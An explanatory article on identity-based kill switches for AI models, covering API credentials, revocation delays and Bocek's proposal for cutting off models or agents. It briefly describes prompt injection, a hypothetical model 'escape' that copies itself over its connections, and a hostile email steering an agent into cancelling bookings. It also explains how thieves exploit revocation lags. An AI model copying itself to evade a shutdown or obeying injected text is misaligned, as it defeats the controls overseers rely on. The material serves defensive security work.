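# Identity-based kill switches for AI models

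## What is an identity-based kill switch?

An identity-based kill switch is a proposed safety control for AI models that would check who is behind each request and refuse callers whose identity is false, stolen or barred. Some versions would also disable the model itself. Kevin Bocek, an executive at the security company Venafi, began promoting the idea in 2023. On its own, the term "kill switch" can mean any way of stopping access to a model or stopping the model itself, from cancelling one customer's key to closing a data centre.

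### Calls and credentials

Most businesses that use a large AI model access it through a model provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. The customer's software sends requests and receives outputs over the internet through the model API (application programming interface). The provider normally keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to itself. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without going through the provider. A switch at the API therefore works only as long as callers have to use the API to reach the model.

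Each request carries a credential, which is a secret, token or certificate that the caller presents to prove an identity. The simplest kind is the API key. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models (*Authentication*) describes it as a fixed secret that the customer's program sends with every request. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes the same arrangement, with short-lived tokens as an alternative to keys. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, every response includes the ID of the organisation that the key belongs to. The provider therefore knows which account to bill or block, but not necessarily who sent the request.

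A hotel key card works in much the same way. When a guest holds the card to a door, the lock reads it and establishes whose card it is, which is authentication. The lock then opens room 412 and the gym but not room 413. That is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated caller may do. If the guest loses the card, the front desk cancels it before check-out, and this early withdrawal is revocation. Until the desk acts, a thief who found the card in the lift gets into the room as easily as the guest does, because the card is a bearer credential and works for whoever holds it. Ordinary API keys have the same weakness. (Cancelling the card also does nothing about a thief who is already in the room.)

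The client calling a model API is nearly always a program, so its credential proves a machine identity, which is a verifiable identity that belongs to software or a device rather than a person. In the CyberArk podcast episode *Zero Trust, Zero Chill* (2025), Bocek gives the example of the padlock in a web browser. When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's server presents a certificate and the browser checks it, with no human involved on either side. CyberArk counts 82 machine identities for every human identity in the organisations it surveyed, and ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* reports a February 2026 figure from Obsidian Security of more than 100 to one in many companies. Both figures come from security vendors, which have no incentive to undercount machine identities.

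Agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions through tools, add to the total because they often have credentials of their own. An agent that pays invoices might need separate credentials for the model, the mail system and the bank. Wil Rockall, a cybersecurity partner at Deloitte, told ITPro that an agent combines aspects of human, device and application identity. It is unpredictable in a somewhat human way and runs at the speed of software.

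### Bocek's proposal

Bocek described the switch in a September 2023 interview for ITPro's *AI needs 'kill switch' and open source influence to remain safe*. A business would authenticate each API call to a model and cut any connection it judged illegitimate. If the model began to act dangerously, the business could temporarily disable the model's network connections or the entire model. The same identity controls could govern which prompts reach the model.

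Bocek considered the idea feasible because most of the technology already exists. Companies already use code's identity to decide whether it may run on a desktop or a server cluster, and systems already authenticate when one API connects to another, so he saw no obstacle to authenticating models too. The interview names three protocols as a possible basis. TLS secures web connections and lets a server prove its identity. SSH does a similar job for remote logins. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that gives each running piece of software its own identity.

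Bocek divided the danger from hackers into theft, compromise and escape. ITPro describes theft and compromise together as attacks that use techniques such as prompt injection (text written to make a model ignore its instructions) to expose source code or model weights. In an escape, an attack or error causes a model to behave in a consistently hostile way and copy itself over whatever connections it has.

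According to the article, the API switch prevents only theft and compromise. It seems right to exclude escape, since a model that has copied itself elsewhere no longer depends on the connection the switch would cut. But even the narrower claim is somewhat overstated, because a paying customer with a valid key can send a hostile prompt, and authentication alone won't block it.

Bocek described two kinds of kill switch in interviews that year. The version above protects a model from suspect callers. In the other, described a month earlier in TechHQ's *The big red button*, the model itself is under suspicion and the business using it controls the switch. Bocek said there that using the switch might simply mean barring certain models from certain services, rather than killing anything, as a routine step much like stopping a factory production line to make it safe. Bocek compared models to web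 servers, which get a certificate once someone is convinced that they are fit for purpose. A model would get a certificate on similar terms, and its owner or user could withdraw it. The second half of the interview, TechHQ's *AI, cybersecurity, and the role of the big red button* (2023), contrasts this with OpenAI head Sam Altman's acknowledgement that the company could shut down its data centres in a catastrophe.

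"We are not talking about one switch", Bocek says in Capacity Media's *UK should consider need for AI kill switch, expert says*. The fullest account is Bocek's article *Why a machine identity “kill switch” is needed*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Each model could have thousands of machine identities, covering the data that trains it, the model itself and its outputs. Code-signing certificates, which show who issued a piece of code and whether anyone has altered it, would verify the outputs. TLS and SPIFFE identities would protect the model's communications with other machines. Bocek compared taking these identities away to removing a passport, because it would make it extremely difficult for the model to operate.

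The passport comparison also shows the limit of the method. A person without a passport cannot cross a border but can move freely at home. Similarly, revocation works only where another system checks for the credential and refuses access without it. A model whose certificates are all invalid can still compute and use any service that never checks them. Having thousands of identities also makes revocation harder, because somebody has to know which ones to withdraw. Bocek adds that the switch would have to kill anything dangerous further along the chain of systems that the model had set in motion. Asked who would control the switch, he told EM360Tech, a technology news site, that there was "plenty still to work out".

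Venafi sold products for managing machine identities. Its brochure *The Generative AI Identity Crisis* calls authentication a "swift, simple 'kill switch'" for erratic AI systems, and a few pages later recommends the Venafi Control Plane, which manages all of a company's machine identities from one place. The argument may still be right, but Venafi stood to sell more if customers believed that every model needs thousands of managed certificates. Much of the later writing on the subject also comes from companies in the same trade.

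CyberArk bought Venafi in 2024, and the following year Bocek's focus shifted from models to agents. In *DeepSeek DDoS*, Bocek (2025) still described a switch that uses each model's unique identity to pause, contain or disable it, but added that every agent must have its own identity and must not share credentials or impersonate a human. Bocek was responding to an attack that flooded the Chinese developer DeepSeek with traffic and led it to halt new registrations. The attack is an odd example because such attacks aim to take a service offline, which a kill switch would also do. Bocek also mentions a DeepSeek database that had leaked API secrets, which is a better example because an operator can revoke a leaked secret.

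By May 2025 the phrase was "identity becomes the kill switch for AI". Bocek said in the CyberArk podcast that an agent has no power switch or network plug to pull, so the operator revokes its certificate and it can no longer authenticate. That October, Palo Alto Networks' unsigned article *Secrets, Out* (2025) made the same argument in nearly the same words, but described the switch as a way to stop any individual agent. CyberArk has since become part of Palo Alto Networks under the name Idira, according to Palo Alto Networks' *When AI Acts Alone, You Need Identity to Maintain Control* (2026).

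### One caller, one agent or the whole model

By 2026 the term had spread well beyond Bocek's use of it, and people were applying it to three quite different actions.

The most ordinary identity-based kill switch cuts off a single caller. An Anthropic customer who suspects that an API key has leaked can disable it reversibly or delete it permanently, without affecting other customers. Few people would call this a kill switch outside AI, but it is the closest thing in daily use to the first half of Bocek's proposal.

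Most products with "kill switch" in the name stop a single agent. Okta, which sells identity management software, uses the term for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but the ones it already holds stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them separately. CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced a different method in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, its switch blocks the agent from executing, keeps it from relaunching and bars it from the company network, so it acts on the running program as well as on its access. With either method, the operator must first identify the right agent, which Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga considers the hard part.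 Parnes said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that operators still have to work out when to use the switch.

Legislators usually use "kill switch" more broadly, to mean stopping the model for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to SC Media's *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario*. The commentary argues that the recent incidents were failures of access control, in which agents could reach systems they were not meant to reach, and that a shutdown comes after the harm. It proposes a remedy close to Bocek's, which is to give each agent a verifiable identity and end its access automatically when its behaviour drifts outside policy.

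The meanings easily run together. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* moves from the House bill to advice on managing a company's own agents within a few paragraphs. FIN's *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026) uses the term for a safeguard that the Bank of England might require organisations to build in, and also for a US government order that cut Britain off from the most advanced Claude models. The three actions need very different amounts of information about the caller:

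| Target | Must the operator know who is calling? | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| One caller | Yes. The operator has to tie the request to an account or a credential. | None, unless others share the credential |
| One agent | In part. The operator has to know which agent is acting, from its credential or from the machine it runs on. | None, if every agent has its own credential |
| The model for everyone | No | Everyone loses the model |

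A provider can take a model offline for everyone without authenticating anybody. Identity matters when the provider wants to cut off only some users, and how precisely it can do that depends on what the credential identifies.

### Whose identity?

Suppose a travel company builds a booking site on a hosted model and adds an agent that rebooks cancelled flights. The company, its booking software, the agent and the model could each have an identity, and withdrawing each one would have a different result.

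The company is the customer, and the provider bills its account. Closing that account stops both the booking site and the agent. Anthropic tells developers to keep the API key on their own servers and send requests from there, so a traveller's question reaches the provider under the company's identity rather than the traveller's own.

The booking software can have an identity separate from the people who wrote it, as Anthropic's key types show. A personal key acts as a particular user and stops working when that user loses access to the organisation. A service account key acts as a piece of software, so it keeps working when staff change, and an administrator can retire it without affecting anyone's login. An older type, the workspace key, isn't tied to a user or a service account. It keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or somebody disables it, and Anthropic now advises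 customers to replace it.

If the rebooking agent uses the booking site's key, the provider cannot tell the two apart by credential, and revoking the key takes down both. This is the practical reason to give each agent its own identity. Bocek says some of the office automation bots of about 2015 to 2017 ran under human employees' identities, which he calls a mistake worth avoiding this time. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular similarly recommends giving the agent a separate identity from the human who launched it, limiting its permissions to its task, and using credentials that expire after a set time.

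The model is the hardest case. Bocek wanted it to have an identity so that users could check whether anyone had certified or changed it, and other systems could refuse to deal with it. In an ordinary API call, the travel company's software specifies a model, but the TLS certificate authenticates only the provider's server, not the model that produces the answer. The identity would also have to distinguish between copies, because one set of weights can run in many places at once. Venafi therefore wrote of identifying each version and instance of a system, so that an operator could shut down one misbehaving instance and leave the others running.

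## How does a model API know who is calling?

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's booking site whether a fare is refundable. The site sends the question to a hosted model, and the model's provider has to work out whose request it is before the model answers.

### The path of a request

The software first opens an encrypted TLS connection and checks the server's certificate, as a browser does with a bank's website. This check confirms that the software has reached the real provider, but the provider still knows nothing about the software except the internet address it is calling from.

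The software then sends a request with the credential in a header and the traveller's question in the body. The request goes to a gateway, a server that sits in front of the models and decides which requests to let through. If the credential is missing, expired or unknown, the gateway returns an error and doesn't pass the question to a model. Microsoft Foundry, a service for hosted models, returns error 401 when authentication fails in this way. It returns error 403 when authorisation fails, meaning the identity is valid but has no role that permits the request.

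The gateway uses a valid credential to find the account it belongs to, which has usage limits. OpenAI's response headers show which organisation the request counted against, how many requests and tokens (short pieces of text) it has left, and how long until the limits reset. Some Anthropic keys work across several workspaces (subdivisions of a customer's account). The caller must specify the workspace in each request made with such a key, or the API rejects the request.

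After these checks, the request goes to a server that runs the model, though the order may differ between providers. The model normally receives the question without the credential, so it plays no part in deciding who may ask. The gateway already performs the check that Bocek wanted on every API call, but how much that check establishes about the caller depends on the credential.

### What each credential proves

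A static API key proves only that the caller has a copy of the key. An administrator creates the key in the provider's web console and stores it on a server. A thief only has to copy the string, perhaps from a log file or from code that someone published by mistake. The copy works until the key expires or somebody disables it. Anthropic lets customers choose a lifetime when they create a key, with presets from three hours to 30 days and an option for no expiry. They can also restrict a key to certain internet addresses, which makes a stolen copy much less useful elsewhere. Setting up a static key takes a few minutes and no other infrastructure, which explains most of its popularity.

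Developers had long put Google API keys in the public code of web pages, for example to display a map, because Google treated the keys as labels for billing. If someone later switched on the Gemini API in the same project, the existing keys also gave access to Gemini, without any warning. Researchers at security company Truffle Security found 2,863 such live keys on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). One Reddit user reported charges of $82,314.44 over two days in February 2026, against a usual $180 a month, and blamed a stolen key.

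Short-lived tokens reduce the time that a thief has. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, defines how one system can issue tokens that another will accept. Model providers use it for workload identity federation, in which a program relies on an identity it already has from its cloud platform and doesn't store a provider's key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets out the exchange:

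1. The cloud platform gives the booking software a signed identity token that says which program it is.
2. The software sends this token to Anthropic, with the ID of a rule that the customer's administrator wrote beforehand.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and checks the token's details against the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that acts as a particular service account. The software sends it with each request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

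The rule sets how long the access token lasts, from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Anthropic also caps this lifetime at twice the remaining life of the identity token, with a minimum of 60 seconds. If the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts at most 20 minutes, even under a one-hour rule.

A short-lived token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. If OpenAI issues a one-hour token at 12:00 and a thief copies it at 12:10, the thief can use it for 50 minutes. To renew it, the thief needs another valid identity token or control of the customer's identity provider, the system that signs identity tokens. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as that provider. If a permanent cloud password can generate new identity tokens, a thief who steals the password can keep renewing access, which leaves the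 customer almost as exposed as before federation.

Federation also takes more work to set up, and it is easy to leave half finished. Anthropic's software library uses a static key instead of federation whenever it finds both. A company can therefore configure federation correctly, forget to remove the old key and go on using it without noticing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a federation setting instead overrides any stored key.

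Mutual TLS relies on a secret that the caller never sends. In an ordinary TLS connection only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the matching private key. A thief can't get that key by reading the traffic or the logs, and has to copy it from the caller's machine or take control of the machine.

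OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes a certificate that callers must present in addition to the usual key or token. The customer uploads a certificate for OpenAI to trust, usually that of the authority that issues the customer's own certificates. OpenAI checks that the caller's certificate traces back to the uploaded one. An optional filter can restrict access further, for example to certificates that name the production department.

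Certificates have a serious limitation as a kill switch, because OpenAI does not check the lists or query services that certificate authorities use to report revoked certificates. If a thief takes the private key of one of the travel company's servers, the company's certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but OpenAI will go on accepting it until it expires. To block it sooner, the company has to deactivate the trusted certificate above it, which also cuts off every other program that depends on that trusted certificate, or write a filter that excludes the compromised one. It can also revoke the API key or token used with the compromised certificate. Bocek describes an operator stopping an agent by revoking its certificate, which assumes that the service the agent calls checks for revocation.

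SPIFFE, one of the three protocols in Bocek's 2023 interview, covers how a program gets an identity. An identity server on the customer's own systems, often SPIRE, checks the properties of a running process, then gives it a short-lived identity document, which can be a certificate or a signed token. Because the server relies on these checks, the program doesn't need a stored password to get the document. To impersonate the program, a thief needs a current document or control of a process that can obtain one.

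The model API doesn't normally receive the SPIFFE identity with each question. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes how the program exchanges the signed-token form of its identity for an OpenAI access token, and Anthropic supports a similar exchange. SPIFFE therefore removes the stored secret at the start of the process, but the model API still receives a bearer token. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) also point out in *AI Identity* that a workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. If a hostile email causes the travel company's agent to cancel bookings, the agent's SPIFFE identity remains valid.

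The issuer can also tie a token to the caller's private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the caller's public key in the token. For each request, the caller signs a small proof with the private key, and the gateway checks the proof against the fingerprint. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is one standard for this, and another uses the client's TLS certificate. The drawback is that every client has to protect a key and use it correctly.

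OpenAI's certificate-based version of federation comes close to this. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* describes how a program uses its certificate to obtain a token that lasts at most an hour, then presents both the token and a certificate with each request. OpenAI doesn't use DPoP, and the token isn't tied to the certificate used to obtain it, so any other certificate that meets the same policy will work. A thief who took over one of the company's less important servers could use its certificate with a token stolen from the booking system.

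A request signature proves that the caller has a secret key without sending the key. In Signature Version 4, the method used by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the caller uses the key to compute a signature from the contents of the request and the time, then sends the signature with the request. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results, which won't match if someone has altered the request on the way. A thief who records a request can only resend it, and only for a short time, because making a new request requires the key.

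AWS has since added simpler API keys to Bedrock, its service for hosted models. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* calls the choice surprising, because software copies these keys into each request. The short-term version is a web address that the caller signs once in advance, according to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*. Anyone who has it can use it for up to 12 hours, so even this signed key works as a bearer credential.

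| Credential | What it proves | What a thief needs | How long the theft is useful | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has a copy of the key | The key | Until it expires or somebody disables it | Very little |
| Short-lived OAuth token | A trusted system recently vouched for the caller | The token | Until it expires, often within an hour | An identity provider and rules to maintain |
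| Mutual TLS certificate | The caller holds the private key of an accepted certificate | The private key, plus a key or token at OpenAI | Until the certificate expires or the provider stops accepting it | Issuing and renewing certificates |
| SPIFFE identity | The identity server recognised the running process | A current identity document | Until the document expires, plus the life of any token obtained with it | An identity server on the customer's systems |
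| Token tied to a private key | The caller holds both the token and the matching key | Both | Until the token expires | Key storage and a signature for each request |
| Request signature | The caller holds the signing secret, and nobody has altered the request | The signing secret | Until the secret expires or somebody withdraws it | Little with ready-made libraries, more without them |

The times in the table apply to a thief who has copied something and no longer has access to the caller's machine. A thief who still controls the machine can obtain fresh tokens and signatures as easily as the real software does, whichever credential the company has chosen.

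### What the providers accept in 2026

All five large providers compared here still offer some kind of static key, though most now advise against using one in production.

| Provider | Static keys | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Federated tokens, with client certificates as an optional extra check |
| Anthropic | Yes, with optional expiry | Federated tokens, and device tokens for iPhone, iPad and Mac apps |
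| Google, Gemini API | Yes, and new ones act as a service account | On Google Cloud, credentials that software obtains from its environment |
| AWS, Bedrock | Yes, but AWS recommends them only for exploration | Signed requests, and keys that last up to 12 hours |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Yes, for prototypes and isolated tests | Tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service |

Google has changed the most, partly because of the exposed keys. Its older "standard" keys identify a project rather than a caller, and Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* warns developers that anyone can use one. Truffle Security reported that the Gemini API began rejecting standard keys without usage restrictions on 19 June 2026. Google also announced that it would reject all standard keys in September, but it removed that notice from its documentation on 26 September, according to Tech Dev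 Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's pages. It is therefore unclear whether standard keys with restrictions still work.

New keys from Google AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, are "auth keys". Each one acts as a service account, so Google can give it narrower permissions, and Google says it can quickly disable an auth key when its systems detect a leak. Auth keys identify callers better, but a thief still needs to steal only the key, because the software sends the same secret string every time. In 2025, Google Cloud recommended that developers using Gemini on its main cloud platform use API keys only for testing, and use credentials from the software's environment for production.

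Microsoft acknowledges that an API key gives full access to a Foundry resource, which is the customer's own instance of the service, and doesn't identify which user made a request. An Entra ID token contains identifiers for both the organisation and the user or program. Foundry doesn't accept keys for its agent service or for model evaluations. Administrators can also use a Microsoft policy to turn off key access across a whole group of services.

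AWS similarly lets administrators block an identity from using any Bedrock key, or cap the life of long-term keys at, say, 90 days. Bedrock also ties each long-term key to a user in the customer's account, so AWS can at least link a request to a named identity.

Anthropic's option for Apple devices lets an app call the model directly without containing a permanent key. Normally an app must send its requests through the developer's server, because anyone can extract a key from an app. With App Attest, Apple's service for checking apps, each installation proves that it is a genuine, unmodified copy of an app that the developer registered. Anthropic then gives the device a token that lasts one hour and works only for sending messages to a model.

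Tools that can identify callers fairly well already exist. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* says that developers never have to handle a static key, but many customers still do. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

### Callers behind other callers

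Better credentials don't help much when the caller is passing on somebody else's request. A certificate authenticates a single connection between two machines, but the traveller's question may pass through the booking site, an agent and the company's gateway before it reaches the provider. Each can open a new connection and present its own credential. The provider can then verify the company's gateway but has no proof that the traveller exists.

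Companies often want a central gateway because it lets them record requests and control spending in one place. *mTLS Authentication*, by Grok developer xAI, recommends client certificates for such cases because they show that a request came from an authorised machine. If that machine is a gateway serving 500 employees, all their requests arrive with the same certificate.

Web applications lose the original caller's identity in a similar way, because the company's own server calls the API. For organisations with certain privacy or compliance settings, Anthropic's API rejects requests that carry the header a browser adds to show where they came from. The company's server has to write a new request, which identifies the original caller only if the company chooses to include information about them.

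The gap matters more once an agent can act on what it reads. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who asked for a task, the model that chose an action, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. This can create a "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. Suppose the travel company's agent is allowed to change any booking. A traveller asks it to cancel a stranger's flight, and the agent sends the airline a valid credential with the request. The credential lets the airline confirm that the agent is genuine, but not that the traveller had the right to cancel that flight.

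An OAuth token can name both the user and the program acting for the user, which works well enough for one step of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain, in which one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. How such a chain should handle the withdrawal of authority is a separate delegation problem.

A company can keep its own record of who asked for what. OpenAI lets a customer attach an identifier of up to 512 characters to each request, and logs it for many of its services. If the travel company gives every question a different identifier and records which traveller asked it, OpenAI can report a suspect request and the company can look up the person. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it doesn't prove to OpenAI who the traveller is, because the company chooses the identifier and could make it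 up. OpenAI also can't use the identifier to block the traveller directly, so it has to block the company or ask the company to block the traveller.

App Attest avoids some of this by removing the company's server from the path. But it identifies an installation of an app, not the person holding the phone. Linking an account to a real person requires identity proofing.

### Copies of a caller

Even when software calls the API directly, its credential may not distinguish it from a copy. If a thief copies the booking software and its API key to another server, both copies send the same key and the gateway finds the same account. A private key stored in an ordinary file has the same weakness, because both copies can produce valid signatures. The provider may notice a change in behaviour, such as a second internet address or a jump in use, but the company may simply have added a server.

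Honest companies also run copies of their software. When demand rises, the travel company might start 40 copies of its rebooking agent, all with one service account. If one misbehaves, blocking the account stops all 40. With SPIFFE, an identity server can give each running instance a separate identity, but this helps the provider only if it can still tell the instances apart after those identities are exchanged for access tokens. If a rule maps every instance to the same service account, the provider still can't distinguish them by account.

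Anthropic has one safeguard that can reveal that an identity token has been copied, though this isn't its main purpose. By default, an identity token that contains a unique ID can be exchanged for an access token only once. If a thief copies the identity token and exchanges it first, the real software's attempt fails, and the failure appears in the customer's authentication history. Such a failure doesn't reliably indicate theft, because the usual cause is a program that retries with an old token. Customers can also turn the check off, and it doesn't protect against someone who steals the access token after the exchange.

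The stronger remedy is to keep the private key in hardware that signs with it but doesn't release it. A thief can then copy the software but not the key, and has to keep using the original device. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without binding it to hardware in some such way. Even then, the hardware only makes the device unique. A company that wants a separate switch for each of its 40 agents still has to give each one its own key, and to use those switches, a provider has to check which key signed each request.

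## How is a caller cut off, and how long does it take?

Suppose the travel company learns that someone has posted its API key online. An administrator deletes the key in the provider's console, and it disappears from the screen at once. But the provider has many servers that accept requests, and each has to start refusing the key. The revocation delay is the time between when the administrator deletes the key and the last request that any server accepts with that key. It can be a few seconds or more than an hour, depending mainly on the kind of credential and how often the servers check that it is still valid.

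### Ways to withdraw access

Deleting the key is the simplest method, but it also cuts off the company's own booking site. An administrator who wants to keep the site running has to create a new key and move the software to it first, which gives the thief more time.

Signed tokens need a different method, because a server can accept one without looking anything up. The token contains its expiry time, so the server only has to check the signature and the clock. To withdraw a token early, the issuer adds its ID to a list of revoked tokens, and every server has to fetch the list and check tokens against it. If the servers fetch it every five minutes, a thief may be able to use a stolen token for up to five minutes after the issuer updates the list. The issuer can remove each entry once the token expires, so short token lifetimes keep the list small.

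The servers can instead check the credential with a central service on every call. The operator then only has to change one record for the next request to fail. This is the fastest method but also the most demanding, because the central service has to handle a check for every API request.

With short-lived tokens, the administrator can stop the program from getting new ones and wait for its current one to expire. This takes at most an hour at Anthropic's default setting. The shortest setting reduces the maximum to a minute, but the program then has to renew its token at least 1,440 times a day.

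Finally, the provider can block the whole account at the gateway. This is the safest choice when nobody knows which credential has leaked, because it also covers any keys the thief has created in the account, but it is also the most disruptive. In October 2026 the hosting company Railway warned customers that their Google Cloud service-account keys might be exposed. Disabling a service account can stop access immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026), but it interrupts every program that uses it. In its guide, Railway told customers to replace the keys.

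### Why a deleted key keeps working

A large provider answers requests from data centres around the world. If every server had to check every key against one master database, a request from Singapore might have to wait for an answer from the United States, and a fault in the database would block every request. Servers therefore keep their own copies of the key records, or store the result of their last check for a while in a cache. Changes reach the copies gradually, an arrangement engineers call eventual consistency, so a server with an old copy will accept a key that its owner has deleted.

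Suppose 40 servers each store the result of a key check for ten minutes, and their checks are spread evenly over that time. One minute after a stolen key is deleted, about four servers have checked again and the other 36 still accept it. After five minutes, about half still do. The thief can keep sending requests until one reaches a server that accepts the key, without knowing which servers are out of date.

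Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay between deleting a key and losing access for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. The median delay was around 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes.

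The results were also erratic. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a thief who sends five requests a second gets about 15 through in a minute. Unlike in the example of the 40 servers above, the success rate didn't decline steadily, so Google's system is presumably more complicated than a single cache with a fixed lifetime.

The keys in these trials had access to Gemini, so a thief could have used the delay to download files and cached conversations as well as run up charges. Keys for Google Maps and BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, behaved the same way, which suggests that the delay comes from the type of key, not the service.

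Leon then ran five more trials from virtual machines in three Google Cloud regions, with all three using the same deleted key at the same time:

| Region | Requests accepted in the first minute of the first trial | Median success rate over the whole delay |
|---|---|---|
| us-east1 (eastern US) | 82% | About 49% |
| europe-west1 (western Europe) | 60% | About 49% |
| asia-southeast1 (Singapore) | 32% | 22% |

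Oddly, the machines furthest from the US lost access soonest. Leon couldn't explain this from outside Google, because a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily connect to Google servers in Singapore. But the pattern held across the trials, so a thief could gain time by renting a server where access lasts longest.

Other Google credentials stopped working much faster. Deleting one of the newer Gemini keys took effect in about a minute, and deleting a service-account key took about five seconds. Leon gives only rounded figures and doesn't say how many trials he ran for each. Still, Google runs all three systems, and the gap is so large that scale alone can't explain the 23 minutes.

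Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood the reply, Google considered the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. On 22 May 2026, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, the label for the most urgent problems. It is unclear whether the delay has shortened since.

At the time of the test, Google told customers in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Customers couldn't speed up the deletion or confirm that it had finished. The console's traffic graph showed requests made with deleted keys, but it grouped those that Google's servers rejected under one label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so an investigator couldn't tell a thief from a forgotten program still using an old key. Leon advises customers to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation and to watch for successful requests during that time.

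Even a delay of a few seconds can matter. Leon cites an earlier finding by the researcher Eduard Agavriloae that AWS accepted deleted access keys for about four seconds, which was long enough to create new credentials with them. A thief who does this no longer needs the deleted key. Limiting what a key can do helps, because a key that can only send questions to a model can't create another key.

### Requests already under way

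Even after every server rejects the key, the provider may still be working on requests it accepted earlier. How much of this work continues depends on when the provider checks the credential.

Software often keeps one connection open and sends many requests through it. This is a minor problem with ordinary API keys, because each request carries the key and the gateway can refuse the next one. With mutual TLS, the client presents its certificate when the connection opens, so a provider that stops trusting the certificate also has to close existing connections, or the client may be able to keep using them. A live voice session may also continue after the provider revokes the key if the provider checks the key only at the start.

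Streamed answers are harder to stop. A model API can send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and the gateway normally treats the whole stream as one request. If the administrator deletes the key 20 seconds into a three-minute answer, the thief may still receive the remaining two minutes and 40 seconds. To prevent this, the provider has to record which credential started each stream and be able to end the stream early.

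Batch jobs can continue for much longer. In a batch job, a customer submits many questions in one file and can wait hours for the answers, often at a lower price. Suppose the thief submits 10,000 questions one minute before the administrator deletes the key. Unless the provider checks the key again before running the job, the model may answer all 10,000 overnight. The thief may never see the answers, since collecting them normally requires a working credential, but the travel company still gets the bill. After a leak, an administrator should therefore check the queue and cancel any unfamiliar jobs.

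### Adding up the exposure

The revocation delay is only part of the time that a thief has. The whole of it can be written as a sum:

**total exposure = detection + decision + revocation delay + work already accepted**

Detection time runs from the first misuse until somebody notices it, and decision time runs from then until somebody orders the cut-off. Measured in requests instead of minutes, the total is the sum of the first three terms multiplied by the thief's request rate, plus any requests still running or queued.

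At five requests a second, a caller can make at most 6,900 requests (23 × 60 × 5) during a 23-minute delay, 300 during a one-minute delay and 25 during a five-second delay. If only 49% of requests succeed, the rate Leon measured from the US and Europe, about 3,400 would get through in 23 minutes. Leon didn't test faster request rates but warns that they might extend the delay.

The figure of 25 requests may also be too low in practice. Programs commonly use a service-account key to get access tokens, and Leon doesn't say whether tokens issued before the deletion stopped working too. If they didn't, the thief keeps access until the last one expires.

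On revocation time alone, a one-hour token that no server checks centrally looks worst. If the customer discovers the theft just after the token is issued, the thief can still use it for almost an hour and send up to 18,000 requests. Detecting the theft can take far longer than revoking access.

In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes an attack that charged about 37,000 reais to their father's card. The customer contacted Google within hours, but the support agent couldn't see the incident because billing data lagged by roughly 32 hours. This customer had noticed the charges on the card, but someone relying on the billing dashboard would have found out more than a day late. The table shows the effect of that delay at five requests a second, assuming the customer ordered the cut-off as soon as the data appeared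 and the thief had no queued work.

| Stolen credential | Longest revocation delay | Most requests after the order | Most requests in total, with 32 hours to detect the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Google API key | 23 minutes | 6,900 | 582,900 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | 300 | 576,300 |
| Google service-account key | 5 seconds | 25 | 576,025 |
| One-hour token, never checked centrally | 1 hour | 18,000 | 18,000 |

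The token is now best by a wide margin because it expires whether or not anyone has noticed the theft, assuming the thief can't renew it. Faster revocation barely changes the total for the other three. A company that would take a day to notice a stolen key should probably shorten the lifetime of its credentials before it tries to cut revocation time from 23 minutes to five seconds. Quick revocation matters more to a company that detects misuse within minutes, or whose callers can do serious harm with a single request.

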